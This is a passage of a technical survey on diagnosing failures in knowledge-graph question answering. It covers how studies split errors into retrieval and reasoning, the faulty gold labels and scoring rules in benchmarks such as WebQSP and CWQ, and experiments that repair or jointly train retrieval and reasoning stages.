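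The same difficulty arises when an agent stops and answers. Suppose it finds that Spielberg directed Jaws and immediately answers "Steven Spielberg". This is a retrieval error, but the same answer from an agent with both triples would be a reasoning error, even though both agents may have lost track of the need to answer with a place. Agents choose what to retrieve based on what they have concluded so far, so a split that assumes retrieval comes first doesn't fit them well. Labelling the decision to stop separately would help, provided the labeller also notes whether the evidence was sufficient at that point.

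An agent can stop searching too early or too late. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) examines an agent that checks claims against a knowledge graph and the web. On FEVER, where most claims need one piece of evidence, 64.8% of the agent's errors came from reaching a verdict too soon. On HOVER, where claims need several pieces, 74.1% came from running out of steps before reaching a confident verdict. More search would help in the first case, but extra steps would not help much if the agent never recognises when it has enough evidence.

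Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent shows other failures that the two-way split leaves out. One language model plans the search, and a cheaper one reads the long lists of relations and results. Terrenzi and Ayvaz read 50 CWQ answers that were marked wrong and attributed 26 to the benchmark, because the question was unclear or the agent's answer was also correct. Among the other 24, the largest group was 8 cases of tool-call errors, loops or exhausted budgets. Another 6 involved a wrong relation or no path, and in 6 more the agent stopped early or failed to apply a condition stated in the question. Because that last label covers two different failures, one can't assign those 6 cases to either side of the split without the individual traces.

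### Were most failures reasoning failures?

Agrawal and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most of StructGPT's failures on WebQSP came from the language model's inability to reason correctly. StructGPT uses GPT-3.5 to choose relations and triples from the part of Freebase around the topic entity. Of the study's eight error types, five are reasoning failures and three are structural limitations, such as returning one of Freebase's artificial nodes as the answer.

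Some of Agrawal and colleagues' examples are clearly failures to reason from available facts. When asked for Niall Ferguson's wife, the system named his former wife, Sue Douglas, instead of Ayaan Hirsi Ali. But they also count "incorrect relation mapping" as a reasoning failure. For a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the system followed the relation for his place of birth. Someone looking for the needed triple would have called this a retrieval error. The researchers give no counts for the eight types of failure, so readers can't recalculate the total for reasoning failures without incorrect relation mapping. Their proposed remedy includes a new way of filtering and ranking relations, which most people would consider a change to retrieval.

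In *Plan Then Retrieve*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe Graph-RFT, an agent that plans a series of sub-questions. For each one, it gets up to 15 candidate relations, chooses one and looks up the entities at the other end. If the graph lacks the fact, it searches the web. The researchers sampled 50 failures from WebQSP and CWQ, with complete and incomplete graphs, and sorted them into invalid actions, relation selection errors, neighbour (an entity one hop away) selection errors, reasoning errors and decomposition errors.

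Reasoning errors were the largest group on both benchmarks, even with wrong relations excluded. This seems to support Agrawal and colleagues, but Song and colleagues define these errors oddly, as cases where the model follows a correct reasoning process and still gives a wrong answer. They suspect that many of these cases come from alternative names for the same entity, or from differences between web documents and the reference answers, so some may not involve a reasoning error.

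Two studies of graphs built from text give stronger support. Zai and colleagues attribute 43% of PRoH's errors to generating the final answer and 33% to planning. The stage that retrieves paths and answers sub-questions accounts for the smallest share. The agent in *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026), which is unrelated to Walter and Bast's system of the same name, searches short factual statements extracted from documents. In 50 wrong answers on MuSiQue, Jenkins and colleagues found 36 reasoning errors, 8 retrieval errors and 6 faults in the dataset. In 23 of the reasoning errors, the agent had sufficient evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, for example by choosing the most prominent candidate or trusting its memory over the text. The other 13 were bad plans, almost all for questions with three or four hops.

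PRoH's small share of retrieval failures calls for some caution, because the retrieval stage also answers the sub-questions. In one published retrieval failure, the question is what type of studies evaluated two classes of drugs before surgery, and the expected answer is "randomized clinical trials". PRoH's answer to its first sub-question already mentions randomized controlled trials, but its final answer is "Comparative studies". A labeller who checked whether the evidence contained the answer would probably have called this a reasoning error, which would make retrieval's share even smaller. PRoH still depends heavily on path retrieval, even though that stage seldom seems to be at fault. Disabling it lowered F1 by about 11 points on long questions about agriculture, while removing planning lowered it by under 3.

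Results from other tasks suggest that retrieval is a leading source of failure. For *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026), researchers read failures of systems that explore a knowledge graph hop by hop. The most common was an early mistake in choosing a relation or entity, from which the search rarely recovered. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests whether agents can identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them. Property retrieval errors were the largest group of failures for five of the six models, at 45.5% to 64.0%.

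Even full traces can lack the detail needed to identify the cause of a failure. In DRBENCHER, 27.7% of GPT-5.2's failures and 32.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's could have involved either a wrong property value or a wrong formula. GPT-5.2 had no confirmed calculation errors, but such errors could account for up to 27.7% of its failures.

The 2024 conclusion therefore seems to hold for some systems that read passages of text, but not for graph question answering in general. Agents that choose their own path through a curated graph often go wrong before the final answer. RoP's failures divide fairly evenly between generating relation paths and answering from them, according to the automatic count by Gao and colleagues.

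### The same error under different names

The next table shows how five studies would label three kinds of failure. Where a study has no exact label, the entry gives the closest one.

| Study | Wrong relation | Misjudging whether the evidence is enough | Correct content in an unexpected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Reasoning failure | Structural limitation | Structural limitation |
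| Wisam and Li | Reasoning error | Query generation or execution | Answer representation |
| Song and colleagues | Relation selection | Neighbour selection | Reasoning error |
| Zai and colleagues | Answer and path retrieval | Answer and path retrieval | Final answer generation |
| Terrenzi and Ayvaz | Wrong relation or no path | Stopped early or condition not applied | Answer also correct |

Relation selection errors are the hardest to compare across studies. If an agent follows "produced by" from Jaws, Agrawal and colleagues would call it a reasoning failure because the model misunderstood what the question asked for. PRoH would classify a similar error as a path retrieval failure. Both classifications are accurate, since one describes the cause of the mistake and the other its effect on the evidence. A fair comparison has to classify these errors the same way in every study before totaling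 the failures, which is possible only if the studies publish counts for each type of error.

The last column also matters, because a system that returns a paper's identifier instead of its name has made an error in the form of its answer. KGVoyager's analysis counts such errors separately, while Song and colleagues' reasoning category probably includes some of them. Two systems that behave identically could therefore appear to have very different reasoning abilities.

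### Small and selected samples

Reading even a small sample is a good way to discover types of failure. If a type makes up a share $s$ of all failures, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one case is

$$1 - (1-s)^n.$$

A sample of 50 failures has a 92% chance of including a type that makes up 5% of all failures. Nobody would have thought to count many of the types found this way. One KGVoyager question asks for the top five papers by number of methods, but all 4,482 papers tie at one method each. StructGPT sometimes replied that it needed more information, and the program around it had no way to supply any. Checking whether the retrieved evidence contained the answer would have missed the cause in both cases.

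The same sample is much less useful for estimating how common a type is. If 6 of 50 failures have some label, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 6% to 24%. Song and colleagues' 50 failures cover two benchmarks with two versions of the graph. If these are split evenly, each combination has only 12 or 13 cases, too few to compare one with another. Zai and colleagues don't give a sample size, so we can't tell how precise their 43% and 33% are. Such intervals are also valid only if every label is right, which the agreement figures make doubtful.

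A larger sample doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. KGVoyager counts each pair of model and question separately, so one difficult question can account for up to four of its 156 complete failures, and the 10 failures labelled as ambiguous could come from as few as three questions. Complete failures are also only about a tenth of the 1,576 pairs, while the average F1 was about 65%, so more than two thirds of the lost score comes from answers that were partly right or varied between runs. Nobody classified those. Giving up may be a much smaller problem among them, because an agent that sometimes succeeds on a question has at least found a way to write the query.

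Once reading has identified a type of failure, a program can often count it across the whole test set, such as an artificial node returned as an answer, a cancelled search, or a yes/no question answered with a list. It is harder to automate the judgement of whether an agent misunderstood a question or only overlooked a relation, and human labellers are most likely to disagree on these cases.

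## Errors in the benchmarks and in the scoring

Terrenzi and Ayvaz read 50 CWQ answers that had been marked wrong and attributed 26 of them to errors in the benchmark. An automatic count relies on the gold answer being right, so it would have classified each of those 26 as a retrieval or reasoning error, although they were neither. Coverage figures and oracle substitution also rely on the gold answer being right, so faulty questions, labels or scoring rules distort them too.

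### An audit of 16 benchmarks

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 benchmarks by hand. They randomly sampled 100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged whether the gold answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear and appropriate, and whether any accompanying query was faithful to the question.

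On average, 57% of the pairs were correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, with sampling errors of about ten and six points respectively. It was 30% for GrailQA, 20% for MetaQA and 98.7% for FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions. These numbers are a little rough. The published rows average closer to 56%, the MetaQA figure is 25% in the text but 20% in the table, and the protocol description doesn't include a rate of agreement between annotators.

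The faults were of several types:

| Fault | Question | Gold answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1984 | He first played in 1984 and returned in 1995 |
| Outdated | Who is Khloe Kardashian's husband? | Lamar Odom | They divorced in 2016 |
| Incomplete | Which heraldic supporters does the British coat of arms have? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
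| Ambiguous | What does George Wilson do for a living? | American football player | Several athletes and fictional characters have this name |
| Trivial | In which ocean is the island of Madeira? | Atlantic Ocean | It needs one well-known fact |

Other questions make no sense. One in CWQ asks for the time zone of a place "where the time zone is Central Western", and its gold answers are three forms of government.

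WebQSP also has a faulty question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis. According to Zhang and colleagues, its gold answer is 2005. StructGPT looked up his birthplace, and Agrawal and colleagues recorded a reasoning failure. The birthplace may well have been the wrong thing to look up, but any place StructGPT gave as its answer would have been marked wrong.

### Correct about the world or about the graph

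The audit compares gold answers with the real world, but a system that searches an old knowledge base should be judged by what that knowledge base contains. The last version of Freebase dates from 2015, when Odom and Kardashian were still married. A system that finds Odom there has searched correctly, and the benchmark marks its answer as correct.

The difference between checking answers against the real world and checking them against the benchmark's own graph is largest on MetaQA. Zhang and colleagues reject one of its answers, a list of release dates for a director's films, partly because it omits a film from 2023. But MetaQA comes with a fixed film graph, and the graph network that Kumar and Mishra tested matched the gold answers to 95.88% of the original three-hop questions. Most of these answers evidently agree with the graph, even if they are wrong or incomplete about the world.

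The same seems true of much of WebQSP. STEM answered 90.35% of WebQSP questions correctly by the gold labels. If only 52% of the labels are sound, STEM must have matched a faulty one for at least 38% of the questions. The audit therefore shows that a high score on WebQSP is weak evidence that the answers are true, but it doesn't show that half of all right answers are marked wrong.

Outdated labels still distort some comparisons, even for systems that use the old graph. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", the gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A language model that answers from memory with a later president gets no credit. When it is given triples from Freebase, it answers "Humala" and its score rises, so retrieval appears to have corrected an error. Trivial questions make retrieval look less useful than it is. GPT-4o answered 90.39% of the FreebaseQA questions correctly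 without any graph, which leaves little room for retrieval to improve the score.

### How wrong labels change the split

Wrong labels can greatly affect a diagnosis even if there are far fewer of them than the audit suggests. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and makes 100 retrieval errors and 100 reasoning errors. Suppose also that 10% of the gold answers are wrong, spread evenly over the questions, and that the system never gives one of these wrong answers. Of the 100 questions with wrong gold answers, it answers 80 correctly, but those 80 are marked wrong. Its measured accuracy therefore falls from 80% to 72%, and 280 questions count as errors instead of 200.

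The 900 questions with correct gold answers produce 90 errors of each kind. The other 100 have wrong gold answers and all count as errors. A check of answer coverage classifies them by whether the retrieved evidence contains the wrong gold answer.

| | Retrieval errors | Reasoning errors | Retrieval's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Wrong gold answers never in the evidence | 190 | 90 | 68% |
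| Wrong gold answers always in the evidence | 90 | 190 | 32% |

A small subgraph about where Murray was born probably doesn't contain 2005, so his question would count as a retrieval error. A long passage about Michael Jordan is likely to mention 1984 as well as 1995, so a correct answer of 1995 would count as a reasoning error. Wrong labels therefore tend to make systems with small subgraphs look bad at retrieval and systems with long contexts look bad at reasoning. XoG and KET-RAG differ in this direction, though nobody has measured how much of their difference comes from wrong labels.

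The distortion grows as systems improve, because they make fewer real errors while the number of wrong labels stays the same. If the hypothetical system were right 95% of the time, with its real errors still split evenly between retrieval and reasoning, retrieval could appear to cause anywhere from 16% to 84% of the errors.

Oracle substitution can also overstate the benefit of better retrieval. If the gold evidence for the Jordan question is a triple with the year 1984, a reader that receives only this triple will answer 1984 and be marked correct. In the example above, such evidence could add up to 8 points of accuracy on questions that the system had already answered correctly but been marked wrong on, and the whole gain would appear to come from better retrieval.

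### What re-annotation found

Several teams have checked how many of their systems' failures were really label errors. The clearest numbers come from a related task, translating questions into SQL database queries. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports a manual review of the development set of Spider, a standard benchmark for this task, which found faulty gold labels on 183 questions that the system failed and 62 that it passed. With those questions removed, the system's accuracy was 96.5%. Reviewing only the failures would have caught three quarters of the faulty labels but missed the 62 that may have given the system undeserved credit.

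*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a full correction of a small benchmark in which each question has a set of answers. Some answers the system appeared to miss were gold answers that the evidence didn't support, and some that appeared to be extra were correct but missing from the gold set. The researchers pooled the original gold answers with those of every system they tried, checked each by hand and published a revised set. A new system could still lose credit for a correct answer that wasn't in the pool.

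Benchmark entity links can also be wrong. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), two language models judged cases where systems that extract facts from documents linked a name to a different entry than the benchmark did. They considered the benchmark's link incorrect in 65.0% of the sampled cases for one system and 63.3% for the other. The two judges agreed closely (kappa of 0.87 and 0.91), although language models can share misconceptions. These percentages apply only to disagreements, so most of the benchmark's links may be correct. But an error analysis counts disagreements as errors, so a similar rate in question answering would mean that many "linking errors" were correct links.

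### Aliases, lists and long answers

A poor scoring rule can mark a right answer wrong even when the gold answer is correct. In WebQSP, the gold answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", and exact match rejects "Australian dollar". The benchmark QALD-9 gives the diameter of the Earth as "1.2742e+07", so "12,742 km" is marked wrong. A check of answer coverage counts such cases as reasoning errors if the retrieved evidence contains the gold string.

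A common remedy is to have a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the judge only when exact match fails. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FreebaseQA from 90.39% to 95.72%, which suggests that over half of its apparent errors were differences in wording. The procedure can only raise scores, since it never rechecks an answer that matches a wrong label. Better matching doesn't always change a diagnosis, and it made little difference to MissDiag's ranking of the four kinds of damage.

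Searching for the gold answer anywhere in the output takes fewer resources but can misjudge answers. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that read text and images, warns that this rule favours long answers and gives credit when the reasoning only mentions the right answer. For the Jaws question, the rule would accept "Spielberg was born in Cincinnati or Los Angeles, probably Los Angeles" because it contains "Cincinnati". The rule can also reject a correct answer, such as "six" when the gold answer is "6".

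*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) shows that the choice of scorer can change how much retrieval appears to help. Its method trains facts into a model's weights, and the researchers tested the trained model with and without retrieved text. Retrieval added 9.0 points with substring matching (69.1% to 78.1%) but only 1.6 points with a language-model judge (88.4% to 90.0%), probably because a model given the retrieved text copies the expected wording. Similarly, the sign of an effect in Canedo's experiment depended on how the scoring program read free text.

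Lists of answers cause the most confusion, because researchers calculate Hits@1 in at least three ways. If a system answers "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam" when asked what religion India follows, and the gold answer is Hinduism, its score depends on the method used.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Hits@1, first answer must be correct | 0 |
| Hits@1, any answer may be correct | 1 |
| Hits@1, one answer picked at random | 0.33 on average |
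| F1 | 0.50 |

*Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* (2025) gives this example the full score of 1. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) calls the same formula a miscalculation. *KG-Agent* (2024) picks one answer at random from an unordered list and averages over 100 repetitions.

Loose scoring hides reasoning errors. A reader that fails to identify which of three retrieved religions answers the question can list all three and get full marks, so the remaining errors will mostly be retrieval errors. Strict scoring would count many more reasoning errors in the same outputs.

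### KGQAGen, step by step

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the faulty benchmarks with questions generated from a current knowledge base, using a procedure they call KGQAGen:

1. It takes a well-known entity from a list of important Wikipedia articles, such as the Nobel Prize, and samples about 15 of its neighbours in Wikidata. The triples that connect them form the seed subgraph.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether the subgraph could support a clear question that needs at least two hops. If it couldn't, the model names entities worth exploring, and the program adds 10 to 15 random neighbours of each. This repeats until the model judges the subgraph sufficient.
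3. GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, the smallest set of triples that supports them, and a SPARQL query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with the model's answers. If they differ, GPT-4o-mini revises the query, up to three times. If they still differ, the program discards the question.

The procedure goes from the Nobel Prize to the Nobel Peace Prize and then to Johann Martin Schleyer, who invented the artificial language Volapük. The resulting question is which founder of the International Volapük Academy was born in Oberlauda and nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize.

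The procedure generated 15,451 questions and kept 10,787, which make up KGQAGen-10k. A manual check found 289 of 300 (96.3%) correct. The next table gives accuracy on the test questions, scored by exact match with the language-model judge as a fallback.

| Language model | No graph | With a retrieval system | With the supporting triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.3% | 27.3% (RoG) | 73.8% |
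| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 59.0–60.2% (GCR, ToG, PoG) | 84.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. GPT-4o scores about 25 points higher with perfect evidence than with the best retrieval system, but it still falls 15 points short of a perfect score. Nearly half of those 15 points seem to come from incomplete lists of answers, because GPT-4o's top answer was correct for 92.2% of the questions.

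The supporting triples may make reading too easy. The Schleyer question has three triples, which give his nomination, his academy and his birthplace. Schleyer is the only entity that appears in all three, so a model could pick him without understanding the question. Part of the 25-point gain probably comes from the absence of irrelevant triples, as with other gold evidence.

Newer results are much higher. *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) set WebQSP and CWQ aside as too error-prone, citing the audit, and used KGQAGen-10k as one of its two main benchmarks. In its system, GPT-5 writes a query, a graph neural network runs it while tolerating missing links, and GPT-5 chooses among the results. The table shows the share of questions that got at least one correct answer. GPT-5 without a graph scores 68.0% on this measure.

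| System | Subgraph sure to hold the answer | Larger subgraph, gold entities | Larger subgraph, own linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 88.4% | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| GNN-RAG | 82.6% | 81.0% | 72.9% |
| SubgraphRAG | 89.8% | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| UltRAG | 92.0% | 90.6% | 84.0% |

Entity linking lowers these systems' scores by 3.8 to 8.2 points, so it remains a source of error on a benchmark with few known label errors. The ranking also depends on the set-up, since SubgraphRAG scores higher than RoG in the first column and lower in the other two.

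### What generated questions get wrong

KGQAGen's final check compares the query's results with the answer but doesn't test whether the query means the same as the question. Revising the query until it returns the expected answer could hide a mismatch. An appendix to *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* goes through the 11 faulty questions among the 300. One asks for the architect of Costa Rica's national stadium who also won several elections, and the gold answer is a politician who was never an architect. Two questions contain their own answers, and two others repeat errors from Wikidata. The appendix also describes the check as requiring only some overlap between the two sets of answers, while the main text says they must be identical. The looser version would accept incomplete answers.

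Some questions can also be answered without all of their supporting triples. The Schleyer question has three conditions, but the triple for the founder of the International Volapük Academy is enough to answer it. A system that retrieves only this triple would get a third of the credit under a measure based on the full set of supporting triples. If many questions are like this, path coverage on KGQAGen-10k will underestimate how well retrievers perform.

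The mix of questions is unusual too. About 42% concern the arts and 17% astronomy, and only 7.5% are short factual questions like those people type into a search engine. Models from one family generated all the questions, which may favour related models, although the published scores can't separate this effect from GPT-4.1's general strength. Because the procedure keeps only questions that Wikidata can answer, the benchmark can't test whether a system detects when Wikidata lacks the answer.

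Other generated benchmarks have similar faults. Expert annotators who checked the questions in *DRBENCHER* traced 35% of the errors to outdated or incorrect data in the knowledge graph, 28% to descriptions that fit more than one entity, and 22% to language-model hallucination. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) reports that some questions in PathQuestion, the template-based benchmark that TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues used, have wording that doesn't match the path in the answer key. A system that interprets such a question correctly will follow a different path and appear to have made a retrieval error. A language model checked these questions, so the paper describes the mismatches only as possible and doesn't estimate an error rate.

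Errors can also arise when a benchmark's answers and evidence come from different sources. InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about images, takes its answers from Wikidata but has systems search Wikipedia. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a question whose gold answer is a range of 112 to 158, while the article supplied as evidence gives 131 days. A system that reads the article correctly may be marked wrong, depending on how the scorer treats a single number within a range.

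*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) introduces another generated benchmark, GTSQA, which has 32,099 questions over Wikidata. The questions cover 27 structures, and each question has a checked answer subgraph. CWQ has no such subgraphs, so researchers often use the shortest paths from the topic entity to the answer instead, but these may run through unrelated facts. GTSQA questions are also harder to answer from memory. Georgiev and colleagues report that GPT-5 without a graph correctly answers 46.4% of them, compared with 68.0% on KGQAGen-10k.

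## Training and repairing the stages separately or together

If most of a system's errors come from retrieval, a better retriever should raise its accuracy more than a better reasoner would. Repairing a stage can therefore test a diagnosis. This test is less precise than oracle substitution, because no real repair removes all of a stage's mistakes, but a deployed system can use the improved stage.

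A full test needs four runs on the same questions: the original system, the system with only a better retriever, with only a better reasoner, and with both. Researchers seldom publish all four. They usually start from the finished system and remove one component at a time, which doesn't show how much that component alone would have improved the original. Zarrinkia and colleagues came closer with KET-RAG by varying the prompt and the context compression independently. Even four runs can mislead if one of the repairs is poor, so it helps to know how much each repair reduced errors in its own stage.

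### One retriever, two reasoners

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced Model for Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering*, trained a retriever called SR separately from the reasoner, so that it can supply subgraphs to any reasoner that accepts them. They attached it to two graph neural networks, GRAFT-Net and NSM, which otherwise use subgraphs chosen by personalised PageRank. The table gives Hits@1 for all four combinations of retrieval method and reasoner, using results they updated in July 2022 after fixing a data leak in their code.

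| Benchmark and retriever | GRAFT-Net | NSM |
|---|---|---|
| CWQ, PageRank | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| CWQ, SR | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| WebQSP, PageRank | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| WebQSP, SR | 65.2% | 68.9% |

On CWQ, giving GRAFT-Net the better retriever, SR, adds 9.7 points, and replacing GRAFT-Net with the better reasoner, NSM, adds 9.5, so these runs don't show that either stage is more at fault. Making both changes adds 13.4 points, well below the 19.2-point sum of the separate gains. The two changes must fix some of the same questions, perhaps because SR leaves out irrelevant entities that NSM could already ignore. The WebQSP comparison is harder to interpret because the two GRAFT-Net runs differ in more than the retriever. Zhang and colleagues attribute SR's lower score with GRAFT-Net to the fact that the original GRAFT-Net discards relations absent from the WebQSP training set.

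SR builds a path one relation at a time. It uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to turn the question and the name of each available relation into vectors, and scores each relation by the dot product. After every step, it adds the chosen relation to the question and computes a new vector. An artificial relation called END competes with the real ones. The probability of following relation $r$ at step $t$ is

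$$p(r \mid q^{(t)}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(s(q^{(t)},\mathrm{END})-s(q^{(t)},r)\big)},$$

where $s$ is the score and $q^{(t)}$ the question with the relations chosen so far. This exceeds one half only if $r$ scores higher than END, and SR stops when no relation does. For the Jaws question, it should choose "directed by", then "place of birth", then END. SR keeps the ten best paths from each topic entity by default. When a question names two entities, it keeps only the parts of their paths that meet.

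Training SR requires questions and their answers, but not gold paths. Zhang and colleagues treat every shortest path from a topic entity to an answer as correct and train SR on its steps. Shortest paths can run through unrelated facts, but this seems to have done little harm. With ten paths, SR retrieved an answer for 90.5% of the WebQSP questions, the same percentage as a version trained on the benchmark's own paths. With only one path, SR retrieved an answer for 71.2% of the questions, and the other version did so for 78.0%.

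The main ablations also measure answer coverage with ten paths:

| Version of SR | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Question not updated after each step | 86.2% | 50.8% |
| Every path three relations long | 74.8% | 66.6% |

Updating the question matters most on CWQ, where SR must track which parts of a long question it has already covered. Learning when to stop matters most on WebQSP, probably because three relations are too many for questions that need at most two hops. These figures measure how each part affects SR's retrieval, but not how much it improves the answers.

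NSM can only choose an entity from the subgraph and has no other source of facts, so its errors are easy to divide by whether the subgraph contains an answer. On CWQ, SR retrieved no answer for 20.5% of the questions, and for roughly another 29% it retrieved an answer but NSM chose wrongly. Not all of that 29% is due to NSM, because when Zhang and colleagues compared SR and PageRank subgraphs with the same answer coverage, NSM did better with SR's. As with RoP and SubgraphRAG, the coverage figures did not show this difference between the retrievers.

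The later system in *Enhancing LLMs for Knowledge Base Question Answering by Chain-of-Decomposition* (Zhang, Gao and Lu, 2026) separates the stages further. A small T5 model classifies relations as relevant or not, and a fixed rule joins the retrieved triples into paths. A large language model, Llama-2 7B, then judges whether each path leads to the answer and writes a logical form. The system scores 86.5% Hits@1 on WebQSP and 77.4% on CWQ. Arranging the triples into paths instead of passing them on raw improved results by 14.33%, although the rule adds no facts. A diagnosis that recognised only retrieval and reasoning would have no category for this gain.

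The language model also plays some part in retrieval. The system prefers the answer from running the logical form on the knowledge graph, and uses the approved paths only if no logical form will run. The logical form can therefore fetch a fact that T5 missed, or the wrong fact when T5 had the right one. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) uses a language model for retrieval but still treats retrieval as its own stage, judging each possible expansion against the question and the subgraph so far.

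### Training the stages together

*UniKGQA* argues that retrieval and reasoning are closely related, so one model design and shared parameters should serve both. Long and colleagues say that most systems treat all retrieved evidence as equally important. In their system, EPERM, a language model proposes and scores sequences of relations, follows them through the subgraph, and scores the entities it reaches. EPERM multiplies these scores to weight each path, then passes the path and its weight to the answering stage. For a question about NATO's headquarters, the path through the headquarters' address to Brussels should get a higher weight than one through Norway to Oslo.

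Long and colleagues train one language model both to find paths and to answer questions from them, minimising the sum of the two losses. A sequence of relations counts as a correct training example if gold answers make up a large enough share of the entities it reaches. A sequence with the wrong meaning can therefore count as correct if it happens to reach the right answers.

EPERM scored 88.8% Hits@1 on WebQSP and 66.2% on CWQ, 3.1 and 3.6 points more than RoG. This is weak evidence for joint training, because Long and colleagues don't report a version with separately trained stages. When they removed the scoring and filtering of paths, EPERM fell to 84.2% and 61.3%, below RoG on both benchmarks, so that step alone could account for the whole lead.

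SR provides a better test because Zhang and colleagues also trained it further together with each reasoner. This joint training gives more weight to paths that increase the probability the reasoner assigns to the correct answer. Each cell in the table shows the result before and after joint training.

| Reasoner and benchmark | Answer in best path | Answer in ten paths | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
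| NSM, WebQSP | 71.2 → 79.3% | 90.5 → 91.6% | 68.9 → 69.5% |
| GRAFT-Net, WebQSP | 71.2 → 81.8% | 90.5 → 92.9% | 65.2 → 66.7% |
| NSM, CWQ | 51.5 → 53.5% | 79.5 → 78.4% | 50.2 → 49.3% |
| GRAFT-Net, CWQ | 51.5 → 56.1% | 79.5 → 79.6% | 46.5 → 49.0% |

Joint training mostly improves the ranking of the paths, which has little effect on the answers because the reasoner receives ten paths anyway. With NSM on CWQ, the answers get slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest reasoning over only the best path, but that would limit accuracy on CWQ to 53.5%.

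*CompKBQA* (Tian, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly small effect for a system that writes logical forms. One language model learns to produce a query skeleton, then the entities, then the relations, and finally the complete query, with each round of training continuing from the last. When the first three rounds each started from the same model instead, F1 on WebQSP fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

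A jointly trained system can still be diagnosed by stage if its stages pass on output that a person can read, as EPERM's do. When Long and colleagues skipped EPERM's answering stage and returned every answer on the selected paths, recall on WebQSP was 79.8%, compared with 76.4% for the full system. So about 20 points of recall were missing before the final stage, which lost another 3.4. On CWQ, 33.8 points were missing before the final stage, which lost another 5.3. The final stage may have lost more than this and made up for it with answers the model remembered, but most of the missing recall was lost earlier.

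Joint training makes repairs harder to interpret. EPERM's path finder and answering stage share one set of parameters, so retraining one also changes the other. The answering stage may also have adapted to its own retriever's paths and weights, so gold paths in another format could give it an unfairly low score. Even for SR, the 2.5-point gain with GRAFT-Net on CWQ could come from either component. Testing the jointly trained retriever with the original reasoner, and the original retriever with the jointly trained reasoner, would show which.

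### What happens when the query runs

A system that writes a logical form doesn't hand over a subgraph, but running the query provides other clues.

| Outcome | Possible causes | Example for the Jaws question |
|---|---|---|
| The query won't run | A mistake in the query language | A missing bracket |
| It returns nothing | A wrong entity, relation or condition, or a knowledge gap | A search for the director of the novel |
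| It returns a wrong answer | A valid query with the wrong meaning, or a faulty gold answer | "Produced by" instead of "directed by" |

Only the first outcome clearly points to how the system wrote the query. In *Execution as Verification*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their language model has trouble telling whether an empty result comes from a wrong query or a missing fact.

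Systems that retry can also hide the outcome of the first attempt. CompKBQA tries combinations of possible entities and relations until a query returns something, then accepts that result. It returns no answer in only 6.0% of its remaining errors. In another 17.5%, the correct query is among the candidates but the system returns a different query's result, probably often because a wrong query returned something first. A log of every attempt would be more useful for diagnosis than the final outcome.

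### Repairing the parts of a query

*CompKBQA* starts by diagnosing errors in ChatKBQA. Of the 1,639 logical forms ChatKBQA generated for WebQSP, 624 contained errors, and many of those had more than one kind. Tian and colleagues trained a model on the parts of a query and added a retriever that suggests relations from Freebase.

| Faulty part | ChatKBQA | CompKBQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 276 | 262 | −5.1% |
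| Entity | 364 | 232 | −36.3% |
| Relation | 528 | 451 | −14.6% |

The repairs removed 223 component errors, but exact accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 75.9%, a gain of about 34 questions. This is partly because a query with two errors usually needs both fixed, and partly because many errors were harmless. ChatKBQA wrote a fully correct form for about 62% of the questions but returned exactly the right answers for 73.8%. For example, if it writes "Maasai" where Freebase has "Maasai people", the later name-matching step may correct it.

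Relation errors were the most common, and supplying the gold relations raised CompKBQA's accuracy by 11.5 points to 87.4%. This supports the diagnosis that relations are a major source of failure, but without similar runs for gold entities and skeletons, it doesn't show that relations are the best part to repair. Some of the gain may also come from what the gold relations reveal about the query's structure. In the ablations, removing skeleton training lowered F1 the most, by 3.6 points, compared with 2.7 for removing either the entity or the relation step. But the later steps continue from the skeleton-trained model, so removing skeleton training weakens them too.

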